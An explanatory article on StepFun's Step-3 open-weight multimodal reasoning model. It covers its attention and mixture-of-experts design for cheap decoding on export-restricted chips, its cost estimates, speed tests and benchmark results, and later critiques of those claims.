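# StepFun Step-3: an open multimodal reasoning model designed for cheap inference on weaker chips

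## StepFun, chip restrictions and the cost of generating text before July 2025

Step-3 is an AI model that takes in text and images and writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. It has 321 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. StepFun designed it to generate text cheaply, including on chips weaker than Nvidia's best.

StepFun, a Shanghai company, announced Step-3 on 25 July 2025, just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened in the city. *阶跃星辰发布新一代基模Step 3 将面向全球开源* (Li, 2025), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, reported that the company had promised a public release on 31 July. StepFun uploaded the files that day to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Step-3 has open weights, meaning that anyone may download its parameters and run the model. Most of what outsiders know about the design comes from *Step-3 is Large yet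 Affordable* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper with 198 authors that the company posted on the day of the announcement.

Former Microsoft employees founded StepFun in April 2023, late in that year's rush into language models. Jiang Daxin, the chief executive, had worked on Bing and Microsoft 365. Zhu Yibo, who leads the technical side, had headed AI infrastructure at ByteDance. When they sought funding, investors had already put much of their money into earlier start-ups, and the first round relied on the founders' personal contacts, according to Cheng in *As AI consolidates, what makes StepFun worth a RMB 5 billion raise?*. Jiang later described the late start as preparation, since the company wanted enough capacity to build models with a trillion parameters. Step-1, with 100 billion parameters, took under two months to train, and Step-2, with a trillion, followed in July 2024.

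Step-3 has less than a third of Step-2's parameters. At the launch, Jiang said the first two generations had led the company to ask which model suits applications best, and whether better performance means more value to customers. Much of that value depends on what a model costs to run.

### How a language model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. The calculation passes through a stack of layers (61 in Step-3), each with two parts.

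The first part is attention, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and the closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value it mixes in. This is how a pronoun can pick up information from a noun two paragraphs back. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. This saves much arithmetic but requires a lot of reading, because the model must go through the whole cache again for every new token.

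The second part is the feed-forward network (FFN), which processes each token independently. It holds most of the model's weights, also called parameters. In Step-3, the FFN has around 300 billion.

Running every token through all those weights would take a lot of computation, so many large models use a mixture of experts (MoE). Designers split the FFN into many smaller networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. According to StepFun's model card, Step-3 has 48 experts in each MoE layer, of which a token uses three, plus one shared expert that every token uses. Each token uses only 38 billion parameters in total.

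StepFun compared its design with two other Chinese open-weight MoE models. DeepSeek-V3, from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, with each token processed by eight of 256 experts plus one shared expert. Qwen3-235B, from Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion per token.

All of these models answer a request in two stages. In prefill, the model reads the prompt and can process all its tokens together because they are already available. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Operators can run the two stages on separate groups of chips. Wang and colleagues assume this setup so that they can study decoding alone.

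### Computation and memory bandwidth

A chip running a model does arithmetic while fetching numbers from memory, and the slower of the two determines how long the job takes. The job is limited by computation if the arithmetic takes longer, and by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second, if the fetching does.

Decoding for a single user is an extreme case of a workload limited by memory speed. Take a model without experts that has 32 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, on an Nvidia H800. To produce one token, the chip must read all 32 gigabytes, which takes about 9.6 milliseconds at its top memory speed. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, takes only about 0.03 milliseconds, so the chip's expensive arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Prefill on the same chip can be limited by computation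 instead. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip uses each weight for 1,000 tokens per read, and the arithmetic takes about 32 milliseconds, longer than reading the weights.

The usual remedy is to decode for many users together, so that each read of the weights serves a whole batch of tokens. With one-byte weights, a batch of *B* tokens gives 2*B* operations for each byte read. To keep the arithmetic units busy, 2*B* has to reach the chip's compute-to-bandwidth ratio, which is the number of operations the chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte. Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches. If each token uses two experts out of eight, each expert processes a quarter of the batch on average, so the batch must be four times as large. Operators can't keep increasing the batch size, because users would wait too long for their answers. StepFun's target was 50 milliseconds per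 token, or 20 tokens per second for each user.

Larger batches don't help attention in the same way. Each user has a separate conversation and hence a separate KV cache, so a larger batch brings proportionally more cache to read. Wang and colleagues point out that attention's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte of cache, depends on the attention design and not on batch size or context length (the number of tokens the model has to look back on). They therefore set out to change the design.

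Long reasoning makes all this worse. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each one requires a decoding step. StepFun's sample code for Step-3 allows up to 32,768 new tokens for a question about what is in a picture. The cache also grows as the model writes. StepFun calculates that Qwen3-235B must read 0.79 gigabytes of cache for each new token when the context is 8,000 tokens long, and 3.15 gigabytes at 32,000. Starting from a short prompt, doubling the length of the reasoning roughly quadruples the total amount of cache read.

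Longer reasoning tends to give better answers, so Wang and colleagues treat cheaper decoding as a way to get a more capable model on a fixed budget. Cheaper decoding also speeds up reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed.

How much a given design costs depends on the chip. StepFun's paper considers four, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei:

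| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Compute-to-bandwidth ratio | Smallest batch that keeps the arithmetic busy (no experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 1,980 (8-bit) | 3.35 | 591 | 296 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 (8-bit) | 4.0 | 74 | 37 |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 (16-bit) | 2.0 | 156 | 78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 280 (16-bit) | 1.6 | 175 | 88 |

These are peak specifications, and the last column applies the formula above to them. The comparison is a little uneven because the H800 and H20 can calculate with 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, while the paper lists no such mode for the other two. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H800's ratio would be 295 and the H20's 37. Huawei has made several versions of the 910B, and the authors used the weakest they knew of. They ran their speed tests only on Nvidia hardware, so the 910B figures support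 only calculations about that chip.

The four chips have no fixed ranking for decoding, because their relative speed depends on how many operations a job needs for every byte it reads. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H800's arithmetic throughput but 19 percent more memory bandwidth. At 100 operations per byte the two are nearly equal. The H800 takes 0.30 milliseconds per gigabyte read, limited by its memory bandwidth, and the H20 takes 0.34, limited by its arithmetic. At 500 operations per byte the H800 still takes 0.30 milliseconds, but the H20 takes 1.69, more than five times as long. A model's designers can therefore decide, to a fair extent, how well a chip like the H20 can substitute for the H800.

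### The US rules behind the chips

The three Nvidia chips in the table are all versions for the Chinese market, and US export rules explain their odd proportions.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) released a rule requiring a licence to export advanced computing chips to China, with a presumption that it would refuse most applications. The bureau said it was concerned about China's military use of such chips in weapons design, planning and surveillance. The chip controls took effect on 21 October. They covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

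Nvidia's two leading products, the A100 and H100, fell under the rule. The company responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips, cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A slower link hinders training a model across thousands of chips, but it does not affect how fast each chip calculates or reads its own memory. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

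A year later the government closed that route. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November. It replaced the link-speed test with two measures of computing performance. "Total processing performance" multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and "performance density" divides the result by the chip's area. Export Compliance Daily reported that the strictest tier began at a total processing performance of 4,800, while another control band began at 2,400 for chips above a certain density and at 1,600 for denser ones.

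By StepFun's specifications, the A800 scores 4,992 and the H800 about 15,800, which puts both in the strictest tier. The H20, which Nvidia announced for China in November 2023, scores 2,368.

Neither measure accounts for memory, so Nvidia could reduce the H20's computing power to stay under the limit and still give it faster memory than the H800 had. The bureau had said it wanted to restrict chips useful for training advanced AI. The rule still allowed the sale of a chip that was fairly good for decoding, which is often limited by memory bandwidth.

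On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, as Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing. The government cited the risk that Chinese buyers would put such chips into supercomputers. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would apply indefinitely, and the next day Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge, according to Nellis and Freifeld's Reuters report, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls halted H20 exports to China and also covered AMD's MI308 chip.

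Fortune reported in August that Nvidia's sales billed to China fell to $2.8 billion in the quarter that ended in late July, from $3.7 billion a year earlier. These figures cover all Nvidia products and are based on billing address, so they are only a rough guide to H20 sales.

Chinese buyers who turned to Huawei faced different restrictions. The US government had limited Huawei's access to foreign chip factories since 2020, and in December 2024 it restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere would violate US export controls, saying Huawei had developed them in breach of those controls.

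Late on 14 July 2025, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the US government had assured it of licences. The licences had not yet been granted, and Nvidia said it hoped to start deliveries soon, but news reports called this an approval. The Congressional Research Service dates the licence to July in one place and the approval to August in another. Eleven days after Nvidia's statement, StepFun announced Step-3, together with an alliance of Chinese chipmakers that TechNode described as an effort to push back against Nvidia's return.

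## How the July 2025 design lowers the cost of generating text

Step-3 combines a 316-billion-parameter language model with a 5-billion-parameter vision encoder. The language model represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. Of its 61 layers, the first four and the last have an ordinary feed-forward network (FFN), and the other 56 use a mixture of experts. StepFun chose few experts and made them large. Each has about 110 million parameters and, according to the model's configuration file, an inner width of 5,120, compared with 2,048 in DeepSeek-V3. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a token uses three experts plus one shared expert. Across all layers, these experts and the ordinary FFNs account for about 27 billion of the 38 billion parameters in use, and attention accounts for another 10 billion.

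Step-3 also converts images into tokens. Its encoder, which StepFun based on an existing model called Eva-CLIP, turns a picture into a grid of feature lists. Two convolution layers then merge neighbouring cells, shrinking the grid to one-sixteenth of its size, according to StepFun's web page *Step3*. Pictures larger than 728 by 728 pixels are also cropped into patches, according to StepFun's *Step3 Model Deployment Guide*. The resulting visual tokens join the text tokens of the prompt, and then affect decoding only through the key and value that each adds to the cache. Wang and colleagues leave the encoder out of their cost analysis.

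### One key and one value for 64 heads

An attention layer has several heads, each of which makes its own comparison between the newest token and the earlier ones. In the standard design every head has its own keys and values, and the cache has to hold them all. An obvious economy is to let all heads share one key and one value per token, but this limits what the layer can express. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-matrix Factorization Attention*, proposed to keep the economy and make up for the loss with more and wider heads. StepFun's chief executive, Jiang Daxin, was one of the authors. Step-3 uses their design, Multi-Matrix Factorization Attention (MFA), which works as follows:

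1. A matrix compresses the token's 7,168 numbers to 2,048, and the model rescales the result to a standard size.
2. A second matrix expands the 2,048 numbers to 16,384, which the model splits into 64 queries of 256 numbers each.
3. Two further matrices turn the original 7,168 numbers into one key and one value, also of 256 numbers each. Only these go into the cache.
4. All 64 heads compare their queries with the same cached keys and mix the same cached values. A last matrix combines their results into 7,168 numbers again.

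*Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026), a paper on attention design, gives equations for the first three steps. These steps include rotating the queries and keys by an amount that depends on each token's position, which is how the model represents word order.

Compressing to 2,048 numbers first saves parameters. Going straight from 7,168 to 16,384 would take a matrix of 117 million parameters in every layer, while the two smaller matrices have 48 million combined. Hu and colleagues tested the idea in a model of about a billion parameters. Increasing the total width of the heads by 75 percent lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.54 to 6.38, but made the model about a tenth larger. Adding the compression step brought perplexity to 6.36 and kept the model at its original size.

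The larger test in "Multi-matrix Factorization Attention" compared MFA with standard attention in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. MFA's cache was 87.5 percent smaller, and its average benchmark accuracy was slightly higher, at 49.9 percent against 49.0. The paper acknowledges that it did not test MFA at larger scale or measure its effect on the speed of a working system. Step-3's language model is about 45 times as large as the model tested.

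Wang and colleagues argue that Step-3's small cache involved no "cutting corners", citing what they call effective rank, the number of attention heads times the rank of each. It is 16,384 for Step-3 and DeepSeek-V3 and 8,192 for Qwen3-235B. Because effective rank counts dimensions, it indicates how much an attention layer could express but doesn't measure how well the trained model uses that capacity.

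### Matching attention to the chip

The size of the cache follows from these dimensions. At 8 bits, or one byte, per number, a key and a value of 256 numbers take 512 bytes per layer. For a context of 8,192 tokens ("8K"), the model must therefore read

512 bytes × 61 layers × 8,192 tokens ≈ 2.56 × 10⁸ bytes

for each token it generates, or about 0.26 gigabytes.

Comparing one query with one key takes 256 multiplications and 256 additions. Adding the weighted value to the output takes the same number, for a total of 1,024 operations per head. MFA's 64 heads therefore perform 65,536 operations on 512 bytes, which gives an arithmetic intensity of 128 operations per byte.

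At 8 bits, then, the intensity is twice the number of heads that share a key and a value. Qwen3-235B uses grouped-query attention (GQA), in which 16 heads share each pair, so its intensity is 32. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one compressed list per token. All 128 heads use that list as both key and value, which doubles the intensity from 256 to 512.

| Model | Cache read per new token at 8K (gigabytes) | Attention operations per new token at 8K (billions) | Arithmetic intensity |
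|---|---|---|---|
| Step-3 (MFA) | 0.26 | 33 | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (MLA) | 0.29 | 147 | 512 |
| Qwen3-235B (GQA) | 0.79 | 25 | 32 |

DeepSeek-V3's cache is nearly as small as Step-3's, but the model needs more than four times as much arithmetic. On an H800, whose compute-to-bandwidth ratio is 591, the extra arithmetic adds almost no time because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle while data loads from memory. On a 910B, whose ratio is 175, arithmetic is the bottleneck. Qwen3-235B does little arithmetic per byte but has three times as much data to read, a balance that suits only the H20 of the four chips.

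Step-3's intensity of 128 is a little below the ratios of the A800 (156) and the 910B (175). Wang and colleagues deliberately left this gap for later savings. Storing the cache at 4 bits while still calculating at 8 doubles the intensity. Multi-token prediction, in which a model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks the guesses together, has the same effect. By their analysis, Step-3 could gain a lot from 4-bit storage on an H800 and a moderate amount on an A800 or 910B, while DeepSeek-V3, already close to the H800's limit, would gain little. With multi-token prediction, wrong guesses also go through the FFN, which adds to the operator's costs.

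### What a million tokens should cost

To turn these counts into money, Wang and colleagues took hourly rental prices: $2 for an H800, $0.80 for an H20, $0.75 for an A800 and $0.67 for a 910B. Dividing each price by the chip's peak speed gives a cost per operation and a cost per byte read. The cost of a token is then the sum of two parts:

*Attention* = the larger of (attention operations × cost per operation) and (cache bytes × cost per byte), plus (projection operations × cost per operation)

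*FFN* = FFN operations × cost per operation

The projections are the matrices applied before and after attention itself. The operations in the first two terms overlap in time, so only the larger term counts. The FFN has no cache to read, and the formula omits the reading of FFN weights on the assumption that batches are large enough to make it negligible.

With an 8K context, the arithmetic for Step-3's attention on an H20 costs $0.0246 per million tokens, and reading the cache costs $0.0142. Only the larger of these counts toward the total. The projections add $0.0155, bringing attention to $0.040. The FFN is cheapest on an H800, at $0.015, so the model costs $0.055 per million tokens overall. DeepSeek-V3 is cheapest when it runs entirely on H800s, at $0.068.

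The same tables allow other combinations. All amounts below are calculated dollars per million generated tokens:

| Model and chips | 8K context | 32K context |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3, attention on H20 and FFN on H800 | 0.055 | 0.129 |
| Step-3, H800 only | 0.063 | 0.191 |
| Step-3, 910B only | 0.078 | 0.168 |
| DeepSeek-V3, H800 only | 0.068 | 0.211 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 910B only | 0.145 | 0.439 |
| Qwen3-235B, attention on H20 and FFN on H800 | 0.062 | 0.193 |
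| Qwen3-235B, 910B only | 0.120 | 0.395 |

Wang and colleagues say Step-3 generates text for about 40 percent less than DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. Their figures support this for DeepSeek-V3 at a context length of 32K tokens, but the saving against Qwen3-235B at that length is a third. At 8K, Step-3 costs 19 percent less than DeepSeek-V3 and 11 percent less than Qwen3-235B.

Most of Step-3's saving over DeepSeek-V3 appears only when the operator moves attention to a cheaper chip, which would more than double DeepSeek-V3's attention cost. With both models entirely on H800s, Step-3 is less than 10 percent cheaper at either length, because reading the cache is the bottleneck for both on that chip and their caches are nearly the same size.

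The 910B rows apply the formula to Huawei's chip. With an 8K-token context, Step-3 on 910Bs costs 15 percent more than DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, and at 32K it costs 20 percent less. The two costs are equal at about 13,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 would cost more than twice as much on 910Bs as on H800s, so the calculation supports the claim that Step-3 loses less cost efficiency than DeepSeek-V3 on weaker hardware.

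The cost estimate for Step-3 on the 910B rests on a guess about price, however. StepFun found no public rental price for the chip, so it scaled down the A800's price in proportion to computing speed. If a 910B cost more than about $0.84 an hour, Step-3's advantage at 32K over DeepSeek-V3 on H800s would disappear. The calculation also assumes that every chip constantly runs at its peak speed and that data transfer between chips adds no cost. No chip achieves that, and if the 910B falls further short than the H800, the estimate understates its cost relative to the H800's. The calculation favours DeepSeek-V3 in one respect, because it ignores a network bottleneck that Wang and colleagues think could double or triple the cost of that model's FFN on H800s.

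### Splitting attention from the FFN

StepFun's system, Attention-FFN Disaggregation (AFD), runs attention on one kind of chip and the FFN on another, passing every token back and forth between them in every layer. The usual alternative is expert parallelism (EP), in which every chip runs attention and holds a share of the experts. Wang and colleagues credit an earlier system, MegaScale-Infer, with the idea behind AFD, but note that it took 150 milliseconds per token, too slow for a chatbot by their standard of 50 milliseconds.

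StepFun's system splits each batch into three parts and processes them as a pipeline. The attention chips process the first part and send it to the FFN chips, then work on the other two. By the time they finish the third, the first is back and ready for the next layer. Each of the three stages (attention, FFN and communication) gets about 16.6 of the 50 milliseconds, or 272 microseconds for each of the 61 layers. If one stage takes longer, the chips in the others wait.

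Existing communication software could not reliably complete network transfers in the short time available, and it used some of the GPUs' computing capacity. StepFun therefore wrote its own library, StepMesh, which runs the transfers from CPUs.

Separating attention from the FFN lets an operator choose the number of chips for each. For contexts averaging 4,096 tokens, StepFun used 16 chips for attention and 16 for the FFN. When the average context doubles, the operator doubles the number of attention chips but not the FFN chips, which still get the same full batches. Under EP, longer contexts keep every chip busy with attention for longer, so the experts on those chips are idle more of the time.

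The deadline also limits how weak a chip can be. Nvidia's L20 can read 235 megabytes in the 272 microseconds allowed. Step-3's projections take up 67 megabytes, which leaves 168 for the cache, or about 40 conversations of 8K tokens per chip. The smaller L4 would need most of the time for the projections alone, and Wang and colleagues advise against using anything weaker than an L20. By the same calculation, the 910B, which reads 1.6 terabytes per second, could handle nearly 90 such conversations at peak speed.

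### How sparse a model can be

The network also limits how sparse a model can be. MoE sparsity (*S*) is the fraction of experts that each token uses, so a lower *S* means a sparser model. Counting the shared expert, *S* is about 0.08 (4/49) for Step-3 and 0.035 (9/257) for DeepSeek-V3.

A chip with compute-to-bandwidth ratio *R* needs a batch of at least *R*/2*S* tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. Each token must cross the network to the FFN chips as 7,168 one-byte numbers and return as 7,168 two-byte numbers, 21,504 bytes in all. The whole batch has to make the trip within 272 microseconds. Putting the two conditions together gives

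*S* ≥ (21,504 bytes × *R*) / (2 × network bandwidth × 272 microseconds)

For an eight-chip H800 server with a network bandwidth of 400 gigabytes per second, the minimum is 0.058. The 910B has half the network bandwidth but a much lower *R*, and its minimum is 0.034. The H20's is only 0.007.

The H800 server's network can carry about 5,000 tokens per layer in the time allowed. Step-3 needs about 3,600 to keep the chips busy, and DeepSeek-V3 needs about 8,400. To reach the minimum of 0.058, DeepSeek-V3 would have to use 14 experts per token instead of eight. In tests with DeepSeek's communication software, the H800's network ran at only four-fifths of its rated speed, which raises the minimum to 0.073 and reduces Step-3's margin.

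DeepSeek-V3's 0.035 just passes on the 910B. StepFun chose a less sparse model because of the H800, the cheapest of the four chips per operation. For the 910B, the attention design matters far more than sparsity.

DeepSeek works around the limit by spreading its experts over more than ten servers, so that each server receives less traffic, and by restricting which experts a token may combine. Wang and colleagues object that spreading the experts makes uneven workloads more likely and that restricting combinations may weaken the model, though they concede that researchers have not studied the latter effect well.

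StepFun's choice also has a drawback, since a less sparse model does more arithmetic per token for its size. In *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Baidu found limits to AFD on ordinary clusters. They agree that Step-3's large experts and higher *S* suit AFD better than DeepSeek-V3's, but observe that most designers are moving towards smaller experts and sparser models. StepFun later moved that way too. Its Step-3.5-Flash uses eight of 288 experts and has eight key-value heads instead of one, according to StepFun's configuration file.

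### The comparison with Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei had already designed Pangu Pro MoE for its own chips. The model has 72 billion parameters and uses about 16.5 billion per token, less than half of Step-3's 38 billion. Wang and colleagues nevertheless calculate that Pangu costs more to run on Huawei's 910B. They put the cost per million tokens at $0.114 for Pangu and $0.078 for Step-3 with an 8K context, and at $0.395 and $0.168 with a 32K context.

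The reason is Pangu's attention design, in which 40 query heads share eight key heads and eight value heads. Its arithmetic intensity is therefore only 10 operations per byte read, while the chip can perform 175 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Pangu's cache is also three times the size of Step-3's, and the chip spends nearly all of its time on attention reading from memory.

Wang and colleagues soften the criticism by saying that Huawei's main aim was cheap training, and they roughly estimate that Pangu Pro MoE costs less than half as much per token to train as Step-3. But Huawei's own account shows that decoding speed was also an aim. *Pangu Pro MoE* (Pangu Team, 2025) describes choosing the layout by simulating how many tokens per second candidate models would generate on two Ascend platforms, with limits of 50 and 100 milliseconds per token.

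Context length may explain much of the disagreement. Huawei reported its decoding tests at 2,048 tokens, where Pangu Pro MoE generated 1,148 tokens per second per card at about 99 milliseconds per token. At that length, Pangu is cheaper on the 910B by StepFun's own formula, at about $0.043 per million tokens against $0.057 for Step-3. Step-3 becomes cheaper only beyond about 3,800 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily reach in a single answer. Huawei could not have arrived at a design like MFA through its simulation in any case, because every candidate had between eight and 16 key-value heads.

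## The 31 July 2025 release and later tests of its claims

On 31 July 2025 StepFun published Step-3's weights and code under the Apache License 2.0, according to StepFun's model card. The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including in commercial products. Redistributors must include the licence text and mark the files they changed, but need not publish their own additions. StepFun also open-sourced its communication library, StepMesh.

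The weights come in a 16-bit version of about 640 gigabytes and an 8-bit version of roughly half that size. The model accepts up to 65,536 tokens of context and uses DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer. StepFun calculates that Step-3 fits on eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each if most weights are stored in one byte each. That would leave room for 800,000 tokens of cache, or about a dozen conversations at full length.

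StepFun released neither the training data nor the training code, so outsiders can run and adapt Step-3 but cannot retrain it from scratch. The model card, release post and technical paper report no safety tests; the closest measure they describe is a filter for toxic text in the training data.

StepFun pretrained Step-3 on more than 20 trillion text tokens in over ten languages, plus 4 trillion tokens of mixed images and text. It then fine-tuned the model on selected conversations about mathematics, programming, science and general subjects. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which used automatic checks for problems with verifiable answers and human feedback or a preference model for open-ended ones.

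### Benchmark scores in July 2025

StepFun published scores for Step-3 and its rivals on six tests with images and five with text only. This table gives eight of the eleven. An asterisk marks a rival's score that StepFun measured itself.

| Test | Step-3 | ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | DeepSeek R1-0528 | o3 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 74.2 | 70.0 | – | 82.9 |
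| MATH-Vision (mathematics with figures) | 64.8 | 47.6* | – | 72.8* |
| SimpleVQA (facts about images) | 62.2 | 59.8 | – | 59.8* |
| AIME25 (US mathematics competition) | 82.9 | 35.1 | 87.5 | 88.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.0 | 76.8* | 81.0 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.1 | 38.8 | 73.3 | 75.8 |
| HMMT25 (US mathematics tournament) | 70.0 | 40.5* | 79.4 | 70.1* |
| CNMO24 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 83.7 | 75.5* | 86.9 | 86.7* |

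Step-3 beat the five other open vision models on ten of the eleven tests, losing only to ERNIE 4.5 on GPQA Diamond. Some margins were tiny. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, Step-3 scored 23.0 and two rivals scored 22.8. StepFun produced 42 of the five models' 55 scores itself, using the same settings for each. A company testing its competitors has little reason to look for the settings that suit them best, although ERNIE 4.5's winning score also came from StepFun's own run.

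Step-3 did less well against text-only models. DeepSeek R1-0528 beat it on all five text tests, by 3 to 9 points. Step-3 narrowly beat the original reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, but Alibaba's July 2025 update of that model scored 92.3 on AIME25 and 81.1 on GPQA Diamond. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, beat Step-3 on all nine tests for which StepFun listed a Gemini score.

In its release post, StepFun admitted that Step-3 was weak at "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and the model writes the code. It also said that during long training in multimodal reasoning, the model, which StepFun promoted for its vision, became less accurate at perceiving images as its reasoning about text improved.

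The third fault was what StepFun called "dead experts". During training, the output weights of some experts shrank towards zero, but the router kept sending them tokens, so they used memory and computing time while contributing almost nothing. StepFun did not yet know the cause. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun's paper on a later model, names two influences. One is a poor balance between the outputs of the shared and routed experts, which large models do not reliably correct by themselves. The other is a training rule that forces an even spread of tokens across experts within every small batch, which can keep experts from specialising. Counting the tokens sent to each expert does not reveal the problem, so StepFun now recommends monitoring the size of each expert's outputs and weights.

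### The speed test against DeepSeek-V3

Wang and colleagues measured a decoding speed of 4,039 tokens per GPU per second in the best minute of a test on 32 Nvidia Hopper GPUs. The long-term average was 3,910. Contexts averaged 4,096 tokens, and each user received at least 20 tokens per second. The researchers cited DeepSeek's published figure for DeepSeek-V3 at the same context length and minimum speed, which was 2,324 tokens per GPU per second. Step-3's best-minute speed was 74 percent higher.

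StepFun did not run DeepSeek-V3 itself, and the two setups differed in much more than the model's design:

| | Step-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 "latest Hopper GPUs" | 128 H800s |
| Method of serving | AFD | EP |
| Attention arithmetic | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Total parameters (billions) | 321 | 671 |

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of arithmetic precision by running Step-3 with 16-bit attention. It needed a third attention server, for a total of 40 GPUs, and its speed fell to 3,321, still 43 percent above DeepSeek's figure. They only estimated the effect of model size, predicting that a Step-3 enlarged to more than 600 billion parameters would reach 3,291, or about 2,880 with 16-bit attention. They credit the remaining 24 percent lead to AFD, but the two models would still have different attention designs and perhaps different GPUs, since "Hopper" covers several chips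 and the paper does not specify which one StepFun used. They also concede that better Hopper GPUs and further software work would raise DeepSeek's number.

The test also allows a rough check of StepFun's cost formula. If the GPUs rent for $2 an hour, the price StepFun assumed for an H800, Step-3's 4,039 tokens per second works out to about $0.14 per million tokens. The formula gives less than a third of that, $0.042, for Step-3 on H800s at this context length. DeepSeek's 2,324 tokens per second works out to $0.24 per million, against $0.044 from the formula. The formula therefore gives nearly the same cost for both models, but Step-3 was much faster in the test. Most of its lead must come from things the formula leaves out, such as DeepSeek's 16-bit attention, network delays, software and the choice of GPU.

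A second run appears to support a narrower claim about AFD, that an operator can adjust to longer conversations by adding attention servers without disrupting the rest of the system. For an average context of 8,192 tokens, StepFun added two attention servers and no FFN servers. It reports 2,643 tokens per GPU per second, close to the 2,693 that simple scaling predicts.

### Timing the attention layers

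The best evidence for Multi-Matrix Factorization Attention (MFA) comes from a smaller experiment, in which StepFun ran all three attention designs itself. Each run used four GPUs and a batch of 256 conversations, with attention in 16-bit arithmetic. The times are in microseconds per attention layer, including the projections:

| Context and design | H800 | H20 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K, Step-3 (MFA) | 281 | 438 | 531 |
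| 8K, DeepSeek-V3 (MLA) | 372 | 1,252 | – |
| 8K, Qwen3-235B (GQA) | 382 | 812 | 791 |
| 32K, Step-3 (MFA) | 791 | 1,452 | 1,484 |
| 32K, DeepSeek-V3 (MLA) | 1,125 | 4,817 | – |
| 32K, Qwen3-235B (GQA) | 1,391 | 3,042 | 3,010 |

At a context length of 8K tokens, DeepSeek-V3's layer takes 1.3 times as long as Step-3's on an H800 and 2.9 times as long on an H20. This pattern is expected from the designs' arithmetic intensities. Longer contexts widen both gaps. The per-layer comparison with Qwen3-235B understates Step-3's advantage, because Qwen3 has 94 such layers and Step-3 has 61.

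The Qwen3 times fit the theory less well. StepFun calculated that the H20 is the best of the chips for Qwen3, but in the test Qwen3's layer took more than twice as long on the H20 as on the H800. The software may have used the H20 inefficiently. If so, the timings reflect the quality of each program as well as each design.

The A800 results are the most relevant to Chinese chips, because the A800's compute-to-bandwidth ratio is the closest to the Ascend 910B's. Step-3 clearly beats Qwen3 on the A800, but StepFun could not time MLA on it because DeepSeek's attention software had no official A800 version. The claim that MFA beats MLA on weaker chips has therefore been tested on only one such chip, the H20, whose ratio is quite unlike the 910B's.

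### Later tests of splitting attention from the FFN

Wang and colleagues compared Step-3 under AFD with DeepSeek-V3 under EP. They did not report a run of Step-3 under EP, which would have shown how much AFD itself contributes. Three later studies compare AFD with EP, mostly on other models.

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues at Baidu published a mathematical analysis that identifies a "dead zone" on ordinary clusters. Adding FFN servers gives each one fewer experts to hold, so its calculations become more efficient. But the network still limits how many tokens reach each server in the time allowed, so the server finishes early and waits. The analysis puts AFD's ceiling on H800s at 33 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic during the expert calculations, against roughly 60 percent for large-scale EP.

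The Baidu team also found AFD more vulnerable to uneven workloads. Under EP an operator can adjust the batch size slightly, but AFD requires adding or removing whole servers. These problems are smaller on superpods, which join dozens or hundreds of chips with very fast links, and for models with large experts, such as Step-3. Liu and colleagues modelled Step-3 from its published dimensions but did not run it.

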